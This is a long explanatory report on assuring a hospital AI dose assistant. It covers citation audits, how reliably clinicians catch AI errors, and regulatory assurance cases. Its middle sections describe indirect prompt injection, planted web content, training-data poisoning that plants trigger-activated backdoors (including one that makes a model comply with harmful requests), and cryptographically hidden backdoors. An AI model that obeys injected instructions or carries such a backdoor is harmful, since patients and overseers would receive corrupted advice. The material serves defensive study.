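Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, proposed measuring citation recall, the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of the answer's citations that support their statement. Every sentence about the outside world counts as a statement, however obvious. A citation that supports only part of a statement still counts towards precision if no single citation fully supports the statement but its citations together do.

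Suppose the dose assistant gives an answer of five sentences and cites five sources, A to E:

| Sentence | What the cited sources contain | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most adults can take up to 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours. | A supports it | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| They should leave four hours between doses and avoid other medicines that contain paracetamol. | B supports the first half, C the second | Yes | 2 of 2 |
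| People with liver disease should take less. | A supports it, D is about ibuprofen | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Alcohol makes no difference to the risk. | E contradicts it | No | 0 of 1 |
| Paracetamol is also known as acetaminophen. | No citation | No | None given |

Three of the five sentences have full support, so recall is 60 per cent. Four of the six citations count, so precision is 67 per cent.

The last sentence is true, but it lowers recall because it has no source. The first sentence would count as supported even if source A were a leaflet that misprinted the maximum dose. As Liu and colleagues put it, "verifiability is not factuality". Neither measure accounts for what the answer leaves out.

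In early 2023 Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that wrote their own answers, and paid people to check the citations. On average, citations fully supported 51.5 per cent of sentences (recall), and 74.5 per cent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Bing Chat had the highest precision and the lowest ratings for helpfulness, and YouChat had the reverse. The researchers suggest that engines gained precision by copying from web pages, even when the copied text didn't answer the question. Four products are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is a reason not to judge an answer by how helpful it seems.

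### Audits since 2025

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SourceCheckup, a program that checks whether cited sources support a model's statements. The researchers ran it on seven models' answers to 800 common medical questions, which gave about 58,000 pairs of a statement and a source. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 per cent of the answers contained a statement that the cited sources did not fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of individual statements were unsupported.

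Two groups have since audited Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that its Gemini model writes above the search results, with very different results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected overviews for trending searches in March and April 2026 and split them into 98,020 claims. The cited pages failed to support 11 per cent of these claims. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, submitted 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7 per cent of the cited statements. A fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation. Counting these as unsupported, as Liu and colleagues would, gives a recall of about 40 per cent, excluding statements whose sources the researchers could not read.

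Both figures may be roughly right. Only 74 of the 7,583 overviews that Xu and colleagues collected were about health, and more than a third were about sport. They also compared each claim with every page the overview cited, so a claim could pass even if the link beside it led to the wrong page. The health audit is more relevant to the hospital, although its questions were longer than typical searches. Overviews also had no citations at all for 17.6 per cent of high-risk questions, compared with 6.4 per cent of low-risk ones.

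Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria written by doctors. Overviews with well-supported statements scored no better for accuracy than the others, and those that cited nothing scored about as well as those with citations. This may be because the model answers from what it learned in training and then attaches pages that seem to match. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports a finding by van Dort and Heuss that makes this plausible: a model's decision to attach a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. A nurse therefore cannot take a link as evidence that the dose beside it is right.

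A faithful citation can also lead to a poor source. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined 761,495 citations by ten models with web search. They judged that 30.6 per cent misrepresented the source and that 27.1 per cent cited an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Models that misrepresented sources less often tended to choose unsuitable ones more often. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources for only 8 per cent of its citations but misrepresented the source in 42.3 per cent. A Claude Haiku model misrepresented the source in 12.3 per cent but chose unsuitable sources for 30.1 per cent. They could retrieve only 58 per cent of the cited pages, and newer models have replaced GPT-5, so the trade-off may not hold for current products.

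Research agents, which search the web in many steps and write long reports, vary even more. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested several on 303 questions in August 2025. The share of relevant statements unsupported by any listed source ranged from 12.5 per cent for GPT-5's research mode to 97.5 per cent for Perplexity's. YouChat's research mode listed an average of 57 sources per answer but never cited two-thirds of them in the text, and three-quarters of its relevant statements had no support. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a different benchmark, on which citation accuracy ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's agent to 94 per cent for Claude with search.

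An agent can lose track of its sources when it passes notes between several models. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a coordinating model that paraphrased a note about a 1992 letter to Berkshire Hathaway's shareholders and dropped the citation. In another report, a claim taken from one World Bank document linked to a different document.

### Can a program check the citations?

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of sources, so most of these audits used automatic support checkers. A checker first splits the answer into claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense on its own. It then checks whether the text of the cited page entails each claim, meaning that anyone who accepted the page would have to accept the claim. A hospital could run the same kind of program on every answer before a nurse sees it.

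The checker that Agnoli and colleagues used, HallOumi, agreed with people on 81 of 100 statements. People judged 67 of the 100 supported, while HallOumi accepted 54. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, HallOumi had rejected a statement that people accepted. It therefore accepted 51 of the 67 supported statements and 3 of the 33 unsupported ones. Across the whole audit it accepted 47.1 per cent. If s is the true share of supported statements, then:

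(51/67)·s + (3/33)·(1 − s) = 0.471.

Solving this gives s = 0.567, the corrected figure of 56.7 per cent. Because the correction depends on only 100 statements, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 69 per cent.

This kind of correction can improve an average, but it can't show which verdicts were wrong. If the hospital deleted every sentence that HallOumi rejected, it would remove 30 of the 33 unsupported sentences in this sample, along with about a quarter of the supported ones.

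Xu and colleagues used a general-purpose model, Grok 4.1 Fast, as the checker, and it matched the human verdict on 98 of 100 claims. It was too lenient on the other two. The sample contained equal numbers of claims from five categories, although the checker had accepted 89 per cent of claims in the full data. If 5 per cent of those accepted claims were unsupported, the overall rate of unsupported claims would be about 15 per cent instead of 11. The first step, which split the overviews into claims, also missed about one fact in six, so the checker never examined those facts.

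The model that checks a citation may also make the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer. If both have learned that a drug's maximum dose is 4 grams, the checker may accept that figure even when the cited page gives it only for adults above a certain weight. They could both misread the same passage too, even if different companies built them.

The audits give mixed evidence on whether AI judges favour models from the same company. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge, and GPT-5's research mode came out best. But its ordinary search mode did badly, with 58.9 per cent of its relevant statements unsupported. Seo and colleagues also used an OpenAI model as the judge, and its scores for GPT-5 were harsh. A hospital should have people mark a sample of its own assistant's answers, because an AI checker that catches another model's errors may miss this assistant's.

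### Do readers open the sources?

Most readers don't follow the links. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed the browsing of a panel of users and found that only 1 per cent of visits to a page with an AI Overview led to a click on a cited source. Many searches are trivial, so this doesn't show that people ignore the sources when a decision matters. But *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study of chatbots in which people also rarely opened sources. ChatGPT's users clicked the most, but on only about 12 per cent of references. Participants were mostly satisfied with the answers, including those from systems with less accurate references.

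Looking more carefully may not be enough to catch errors either. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a large experiment in which people who saw references spent more time on the first answer and clicked more. Invalid links did not significantly reduce these people's trust in an answer.

Checking a citation properly also takes time. Liu and colleagues' annotators needed about four minutes to rate an answer and check its citations. At that rate, a hospital whose nurses ask 50,000 questions a year would need more than 3,300 hours to check the answers, or roughly two full-time jobs. A nurse is unlikely to spend four minutes on each answer during a drug round.

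Readers without that time judge an answer by whether it seems plausible. Family doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* described checking answers against their own knowledge and gut feeling, as well as looking at the sources. "It looks right. I can use this one," one Dutch doctor said. Judging by plausibility can catch a dose of 40 grams, but fluent writing makes ordinary mistakes look right too. A confident tone is no more reliable as a guide. In the 2025 audit, more than 90 per cent of the answers Perplexity's search engine gave to debate questions were worded very confidently, and most of those answers gave only one side.

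### Do experts correct wrong advice?

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 doctors working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors first answered alone. They were then shown an answer with cited sources, produced by CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and they could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

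This shows that the advice helped the doctors, but the hospital also needs to know whether doctors catch errors in it. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The doctor had started with the right answer in 48 of those 92 and kept it in 31. In the other 44, the doctor had started with a wrong answer and never found the right one. The doctors therefore ended up right in only about a third of the cases where CORA was wrong.

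They also ended up wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right. They would have scored 87.5 per cent if they had accepted every answer from CORA, so their review added more errors than it removed. This was a written quiz, and doctors might do better with a patient in front of them.

When CORA gave a wrong answer, 23 of 25 doctors who had started with the right one kept it if they judged that none of CORA's sources supported the wrong answer. Only 8 of 23 kept it if they thought at least one source did. These numbers are small, and supportive citations were not randomly assigned, so doctors who already found the wrong answer tempting may have been quicker to see support for it. Still, citations seem to have helped doctors reject poorly sourced errors while making better-sourced ones harder to resist.

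Review worked better in a randomised trial with pathologists, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The system, which analyses images of lung tissue and is not a chatbot, displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 readings. Only 12 readings met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. The pathologists had the tissue image in front of them and could judge the evidence for themselves, whereas a nurse who reads a dose doesn't see the evidence unless she opens the table.

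Other trials confirm that a model's advice can improve doctors' decisions without making doctors with the model better than the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors who used GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In another trial, published in 2026, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. Again, doctors with AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

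### When errors become rare

Suppose the dose assistant gives a wrong answer to 2 per cent of questions and reviewers catch 70 per cent of the errors. If e is the model's error rate and c is the share of errors that reviewers catch, the share of answers that are wrong and still pass is:

e × (1 − c) = 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006, or 0.6 per cent.

Of 50,000 answers a year, 1,000 are wrong. Reviewers catch 700 of these, and the other 300 reach a patient's treatment. If reviewers catch only a third, as the dermatologists did, about 670 get through.

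The calculation so far treats c as fixed, but it may well fall as the model improves. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review from 2010 that explained over-reliance on automation in aviation, medicine and the military by how people divide their attention. At an error rate of 2 per cent, a reviewer sees a wrong answer about once in 50. At 0.5 per cent it is once in 200, and she has good reason to turn her attention to other work. The catch rates in this table are assumptions, chosen to show what could happen:

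| Model's error rate | Errors that reviewers catch | Wrong answers that pass | Number in 50,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 0.6% | 300 |
| 1% | 70% | 0.3% | 150 |
| 1% | 40% | 0.6% | 300 |
| 1% | 30% | 0.7% | 350 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 0.4% | 200 |

If the model's error rate halves but reviewers catch 40 per cent of errors instead of 70, as many errors get through as before, and if they catch only 30 per cent, more do. But once the model errs in fewer than 0.6 per cent of answers, fewer errors get through than at the start even if reviewers catch none. The hospital is then relying on the model's accuracy and paying for a review that adds little.

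An average catch rate also doesn't show which errors reviewers miss. They might catch nearly every tenfold overdose but almost never notice a missing warning about liver disease, because an omission gives them no sentence or citation to check. In the health audit of AI Overviews, missing content accounted for 89 per cent of the accuracy points lost.

A hospital can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by slipping answers it knows are wrong into their queue. It would need to withdraw any they approve before a nurse acts on them. If reviewers catch 70 out of 100, the true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 60 and 79 per cent. The planted errors should include omissions and well-cited mistakes as well as absurd doses. Reviewers would also see errors more often, which might help keep them alert.

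## Does the assurance hold when someone tries to corrupt the answers?

Tests, statistical filters and human review all measure how often a system goes wrong by accident. If the dose assistant answers 3,000 of the nurses' questions correctly, the hospital can infer that few ordinary questions lead to errors, but it learns much less about errors that someone causes on purpose. An attacker needs only one way to make the assistant fail, and can use it repeatedly even if it would rarely come up by chance.

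An attacker can corrupt an answer without asking the question, because an assistant that searches the web reads documents that strangers wrote. A nurse could ask the same question about a medicine two days in a row and get a right answer on Monday and a wrong one on Tuesday, because a new page appeared overnight. Monday's test results would not have predicted this. A coverage guarantee would not have either, because it holds only if Tuesday's answers go wrong in the same way as the calibration answers did.

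Strangers can publish false claims where the system will find them, hide instructions to the model in a document, or place text in the data developers use to train the next model.

### Planted web content

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that spread claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. The sites have hardly any human visitors but try to rank highly in the search results that chatbots draw on, according to Tweakers' *Russisch netwerk kan AI-chatbots beïnvloeden met nepnieuws*. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims and collected 450 answers. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33 per cent of the answers,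 debunked them in 48 per cent and gave no information in 18 per cent.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute NewsGuard's findings. They object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts, used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In their own test, they put 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5 per cent) supported the false claim, and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Their test was also limited, to English prompts and a single day in April 2025.

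Nearly all the citations of Pravda sites were in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream media had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame data voids, topics on which reliable information is scarce, rather than a successful campaign to manipulate chatbots. This distinction matters for judging Russia's influence, but a hospital would still be at risk, because an attacker who wants to corrupt advice about a rare medicine can look for a data void and fill it. Lawfare describes false stories spreading this way, from fringe websites into the material that chatbots summarise. A model is also least likely to have learned rare facts in training, so it has little other knowledge to weigh against the planted page.

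NewsGuard also regularly audits how often chatbots repeat false claims in the news generally. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that 35 per cent of answers repeated such claims in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of just over 28 per cent for 11 chatbots in January 2026. That audit used only ten false claims, so one unusually convincing claim could shift the result by several points.

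In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR published a test it had run with NewsGuard. They wrote 30 questions based on recent false stories from China, Iran and Russia and put them to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise. On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time (NPR, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). The chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries above search results did so more often.

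Readers may therefore be better off with a chatbot than with a search engine. But none of these audits measures how often ordinary users receive propaganda, because the testers chose questions that would invite it. They also chose false stories that someone had already exposed. A chatbot can find a fact-check of a famous lie about a monastery, but probably not of a new lie about an obscure drug.

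### Hidden instructions

A language model receives the nurse's question and the retrieved documents as one text, and it cannot reliably separate instructions from information. Someone can therefore try to dictate the model's answer by putting an instruction in a document. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how one malicious passage among ten search results affects a model's answers. Without an attack, the small model Llama 2 7B answered 61 per cent of questions about current events correctly. When the malicious passage contained an instruction, accuracy fell to 1 per cent, and the model gave the attacker's chosen answer 97 per cent of the time. When the passage presented a false answer as fact, accuracy fell to 9 per cent. Newer models may resist such attacks better than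 Llama 2, which dates from 2023, but nobody has proved that any of them always will.

Letting a system decline to answer doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can exploit that too. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a known attack in which a single planted document makes a system refuse to answer a particular question. A drug company or its rival could use this to suppress a safety warning without publishing anything false.

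### Poisoned training data

Developers train language models on text from the public web, so an attacker can try to poison a model by planting text there before training. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more data.

The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents were meant to plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In this case, the model would write gibberish after a particular phrase.

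A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest models, those 250 made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text. If success had depended on the percentage, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the share that worked on the smallest models. Without the trigger phrase, the models wrote normally, so a test that left it out would have shown nothing wrong.

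Gibberish is harmless and easy to notice. In another experiment, the researchers poisoned the later stage of training in which a model learns to refuse dangerous requests. Llama 3.1 8B then complied with harmful requests that included the trigger but still refused those without it. Here too, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

None of these experiments planted a false fact, so they don't show that 250 web pages could change a model's answer about paracetamol. Many accurate pages about paracetamol would contradict the false ones, whereas nothing in the ordinary training data contradicts an association with a phrase that appears nowhere else. The largest model tested was also small by current standards. In another experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, though the speed varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned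 text. Still, the study undermines the argument that a model is safe because its training data is too large for anyone to influence.

### Backdoors that no outside test can find

A developer who plants a backdoor can hide it much better than a stranger can. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last few digits of the amount requested. It could then sell this service to applicants.

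The simplest construction uses a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message but that anyone can check. Let h be the honest program and x an application. The backdoored program g first checks whether certain unimportant digits of x form a valid signature for the rest:

g(x) = "approve" if x contains a valid signature, and g(x) = h(x) otherwise.

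Suppose an auditor can run both programs as often as she likes but cannot look inside them. She would have to forge a signature to find an application on which they differ. A standard assumption in cryptography is that nobody can do that in a feasible amount of time. If it holds, she will never find such an application in practice.

This is consistent with the 3/n rule. The two programs have practically the same error rate on ordinary applications, and a test measures that rate correctly. But the test doesn't measure the error rate on applications that people have paid the company to alter.

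An auditor who can read the program might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result for two simple kinds of network, where the dishonest developer tampers only with the random numbers used in training. No efficient method can distinguish the resulting network from an honest one, even given the finished network and all its training data, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. This also limits the robustness proofs that researchers compute for small networks. A sound verifier cannot prove the backdoored network robust, because it isn't. If an efficient and sound verifier could prove the honest network robust, it would therefore distinguish the two, which the result rules out.

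The stronger result doesn't cover transformers, so it leaves open whether an auditor with full access to a language model could find every backdoor. The signature construction is more general, and a developer could build a similar check into a language model, so an auditor who only sends questions and reads answers cannot rule out a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that for any classifier from an untrusted source, "the risks associated with a potential planted backdoor must be assumed." They prove that such backdoors are possible but give no evidence that any commercial model contains one.

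They also consider ways to remove a backdoor without finding it. The customer could train the model a little further, but they show that signature backdoors can survive this. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor if the customer knows roughly how much an attacker would alter the input, though an attacker who knows about the noise can design the backdoor to survive it. The developer could instead prove that it ran an agreed training procedure with random numbers it didn't choose. This would require far more computation than the training itself, and it works only if the customer can specify the whole procedure.

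A stranger who can only contribute training examples is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if an attacker's secret affects only how the examples are labelled, the backdoor cannot have this kind of protection. Suppose a model learns to recognise triggers from 1,000 labelled examples. A defender with 1,000 such examples can run the same training and obtain a copy of the rule, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn would also have been too hard for the model. But the defender first needs representative examples of the trigger, and a hospital that doesn't suspect a backdoor has none. Kaneko's proof does not cover discovering that a backdoor exists.

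### Combining answers from separate documents

Some defences against corrupted documents come with proofs. Xiang and colleagues have the model answer from each document separately and combine the answers, so one document cannot influence how the model reads the others.

Suppose the dose assistant retrieves ten documents and has to choose a maximum dose from a fixed list. The program asks the model the question ten times, with one document each time, and returns the most common answer. An attacker who gets one document into the top ten pushes out the lowest-ranked honest one, so nine honest documents remain. Suppose a of these nine lead to the most common answer and b lead to the runner-up. The attacker can add at most one to b, so if a − b is greater than 1, the result cannot change, whatever the malicious document contains.

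| Answers from the nine honest documents | After the attacker's best move | Can the attacker change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 for 4 g, 2 for 3 g, 1 with no answer | 6 to 3 | No |
| 5 for 4 g, 4 for 3 g | 5 to 5 | Possibly |
| 6 for 40 g, 3 for 4 g | 6 to 4 | No |

In the last row, six websites have copied the same misprint. The guarantee is only that one attacker cannot overturn the majority, so it still holds even though the majority's answer is wrong and would be fatal. Xiang and colleagues therefore compare the protected answers with known correct ones when they report results.

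Free-text answers are harder to count, because "4 grams" and "no more than 4 g a day" mean the same thing. One version of the method extracts the keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and has the model write a final answer using only those keywords. With ten answers, the standard setting keeps a keyword that appears in at least two. An attacker with one document cannot remove a keyword that two honest answers contain, or introduce one that no honest answer contains. The attacker can only affect whether the program keeps keywords that appear in exactly one honest answer. To get a guarantee, the program generates the final answer for every combination of those keywords and takes the worst.

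The table shows results for Llama 2 7B with ten passages. The last column gives the share of questions on which the answer is provably correct whatever an attacker puts in one passage. For biographies, it gives a quality score out of 100 instead.

| Task | No defence, no attack | Defence, no attack | Guaranteed with one corrupted passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 79 | 78 | 69 |
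| Short answers, current events | 61 | 64 | 34 |
| Short answers, general knowledge | 57 | 56 | 31 |
| Biographies | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

The defence barely lowers accuracy on short answers but lowers it by about ten points on biographies, and by 15 points for one version of the defence used with another model, Mistral 7B. Answers took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long. The guaranteed figures are worst cases, and the attacks that Xiang and colleagues tried did much less damage. Accuracy on current events stayed at 64 per cent under both attacks.

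If only one of the ten documents warns about liver disease, the keyword method drops the warning even when nobody is attacking, because it cannot distinguish a true claim found in one document from a false one. The averages don't show this kind of omission, which matters in medicine.

The guarantee also requires honest documents to outnumber malicious ones, so it no longer holds when five of the ten are corrupt. An honest majority is a reasonable assumption for a popular topic but not for a data void, where most of the search results may come from a network of sites that repeat one another.

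*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that an attacker finds it harder to reach the top of the search results than the bottom. Its program looks for contradictions between the separate answers and keeps the largest set of documents whose answers agree, preferring higher-ranked documents to break ties. The proof allows up to a fifth of the documents to be corrupt, but it depends on a neural network that detects contradictions. If nine in ten documents are honest, the network's rate of wrongly reporting a contradiction between two honest answers must be below about 5.6 per cent. The paper's network was about 91 per cent accurate on a standard test and 70 per cent accurate on a deliberately difficult one. These tests don't measure exactly what the proof requires, but they give little reason to assume that the network meets the requirement. The proof also applies only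 when there are enough documents, so the evidence for ten documents comes from experiments.

Tan and colleagues instead limit how far corrupted documents can shift the meaning of the combined text, measured as the distance between its numerical representations. When a fifth of the retrieved texts were poisoned, their system answered 71 per cent of questions correctly on one dataset, and the attack succeeded 1 per cent of the time. They designed the system mainly to resist false content rather than hidden instructions. A small measured shift also doesn't guarantee a small error in the dose, because "4 grams" and "40 grams" may have very similar representations.

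### Signed sources

A hospital can avoid relying on a majority of strangers if it knows who wrote each document. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has a standard for this. The document's publisher uses software that attaches statements about where the file came from and how it was made, binds them to the file's contents, and signs the result with a secret key. If anyone later changes a digit in the file, the signature check fails. C2PA's *Content Credentials* bases trust decisions on the signer's identity.

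A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the file's contents are true. The hospital pharmacy's signature on a table with a misprinted dose is valid, and so is a propaganda site's signature on its own article. Even the attached statements about a file's origin are only the signer's claims. C2PA (2025) explains that its credentials "do not provide value judgments" about whether this information is true. The signature covers only the source, not the sentence that a language model writes after reading it.

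A hospital that already knows whom to trust can still use signatures. It can let the dose assistant read only files signed by its own pharmacy or the national medicines regulator, which keeps out strangers' web pages, including any with hidden instructions. Ordinary code can enforce this without judging what any document means. The restriction doesn't protect against poisoned training data or a dishonest developer, and the assistant may miss a new safety warning until an approved publisher signs it. It suits a hospital's list of medicines much better than a news chatbot, whose users may ask about events that no approved publisher has covered yet.

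## What do assurance cases, standards and laws accept in place of proof?

Regulators approve airliners, insulin pumps and nuclear power stations without asking for proof that they will never fail. Certification usually depends on whether a product reduces the risk of specific losses to an acceptable level, as Leveson (2016) notes in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. Some regulators prescribe the steps developers must take to show that the risk is acceptable, while others ask developers to make the argument themselves.

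### Software for aircraft

Aviation relies mostly on prescribed steps. Developers of airliner software usually follow DO-178C, a standard that American and European aviation bodies issued in 2011. They first work out the worst effect a software fault could have on the aircraft. This sets a level from A to E, which determines how many objectives they have to meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
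|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 | Every condition, shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Suppose the hospital's lookup program displays a dose only if the name matches and the row is up to date. At level C, one test in which the program displays a dose is enough, because it runs every statement. Level B also requires a test in which the program displays nothing, such as one with a misspelled name. Only level A requires the developer to test an outdated row as well.

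A program can meet all 71 objectives that DO-178C sets for level A software and still contain a bug, and the standard does not give a failure rate for level A. Regulators want catastrophic failures to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli showed that nobody can confirm such a rate by testing, so regulators accept strict development methods instead.

A supplement called DO-333 lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal proofs, but doesn't require proofs even at level A. Developers who use them must justify the method and its assumptions, and still have to run some tests on the real hardware.

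These rules fit neural networks badly. A network runs the same instructions on almost any picture, so a few tests can execute every statement and still reveal very little. DO-178C also calls for tracing each piece of code to a requirement, and nobody can do that for an individual parameter.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is therefore writing separate rules for machine learning. EASA expects evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain", including checks on the training data, robustness tests and monitoring in service. Its first formal proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A second proposal, planned for 2026, was to extend the framework to the rules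 for particular areas of aviation. EASA has also drafted guidance on reinforcement learning and on automation that runs with no person present. A developer putting a language model in a cockpit would still have no settled list of objectives to meet.

A hospital could borrow the idea of a declared domain. For the dose assistant, that domain might be questions about adult doses of one medicine at a time, from the hospital's own table.

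### Medical software and general chatbots

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for "reasonable assurance" that a medical device is safe and effective, and it asks for more evidence when the risk is higher. The maker of a moderate-risk device usually has to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The maker of a high-risk device usually has to submit clinical evidence. Makers of AI software can also ask the FDA to authorise a plan for future changes, which sets out the tests each new version must pass. Such a plan helps the hospital when its provider replaces the model.

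A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals from these rules. To qualify, the software must support a professional's decision, work with ordinary medical information, and not analyse medical images or signals. It must also let the professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. The dose assistant has a better claim to this exemption if it shows the nurse the table row behind its answer. A version for patients would not qualify.

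The last condition assumes that professionals who can check a recommendation will do so, which the experiments on human review give reason to doubt.

General chatbots mostly escape regulation for another reason. The FDA considers a product's intended use, which it judges largely by the maker's own claims. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A patient might therefore read the same sentence about paracetamol in a regulated device and in an unregulated chatbot, and face the same risk in acting on it.

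### Building an assurance case

Since 2014 the FDA has recommended that makers of infusion pumps submit an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. When the argument is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that railway and car makers have long had to produce safety cases, and that regulators increasingly require them for medical devices.

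*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the form to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s analysed arguments that make a conclusion probable rather than certain. Such an argument has a claim, evidence for it, a warrant that explains why the evidence supports the claim, and a rebuttal that describes circumstances in which the claim would be false. For example, the hospital might claim that the dose assistant rarely picks the wrong medicine. Its evidence would be 3,000 correct answers, and its warrant would be that the questions were a random sample of what nurses ask.

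An opponent can attack this argument in two ways. She can contradict the claim by showing that the assistant confused two medicines forty times last week. She can also show that pharmacists invented the test questions, which doesn't show the claim is false but removes the reason to believe it. Hawkins calls this second attack undercutting.

Hawkins illustrates the method with an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", and each of those terms must first be defined. "Adequately safe" means the maker has reduced every risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The argument then splits into one claim for each hazard: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection.

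The hospital can build its case the same way. Suppose it restricts the dose assistant to its own formulary, the table of 500 medicines. The model only chooses a row, and ordinary code displays the name, dose and warnings from that row. The top claim is that the assistant is acceptably safe for nurses who look up the maximum daily dose of one medicine for an adult. With invented evidence, the case might look like this:

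| Hazard | Claim | Evidence | Possible rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen shows a dose that differs from the table | The code displays the chosen row unchanged | Machine-checked proof of the code, and a signature on the table | The screen cuts off long names |
| The table is wrong | Every row matches the national reference | Two pharmacists checked each row separately | Both used an outdated edition |
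| The model chooses the wrong medicine | This is rare, and nurses usually notice | No wrong row in 3,000 sampled questions; nurses caught 70 of 100 planted errors | The provider has since replaced the model |
| The dose is wrong for this patient | Nurses act on the warnings in the row | All nurses completed training | Nobody has measured how often nurses miss a warning |

The hospital's test for wrong medicines puts the error rate at no more than about 1 in 1,000, or 50 wrong rows in 50,000 questions a year. If nurses catch only 60 per cent of them, which is compatible with 70 out of 100, up to about 20 a year get through. The hospital must decide whether it can accept that number, and the answer depends on which medicines the model confuses.

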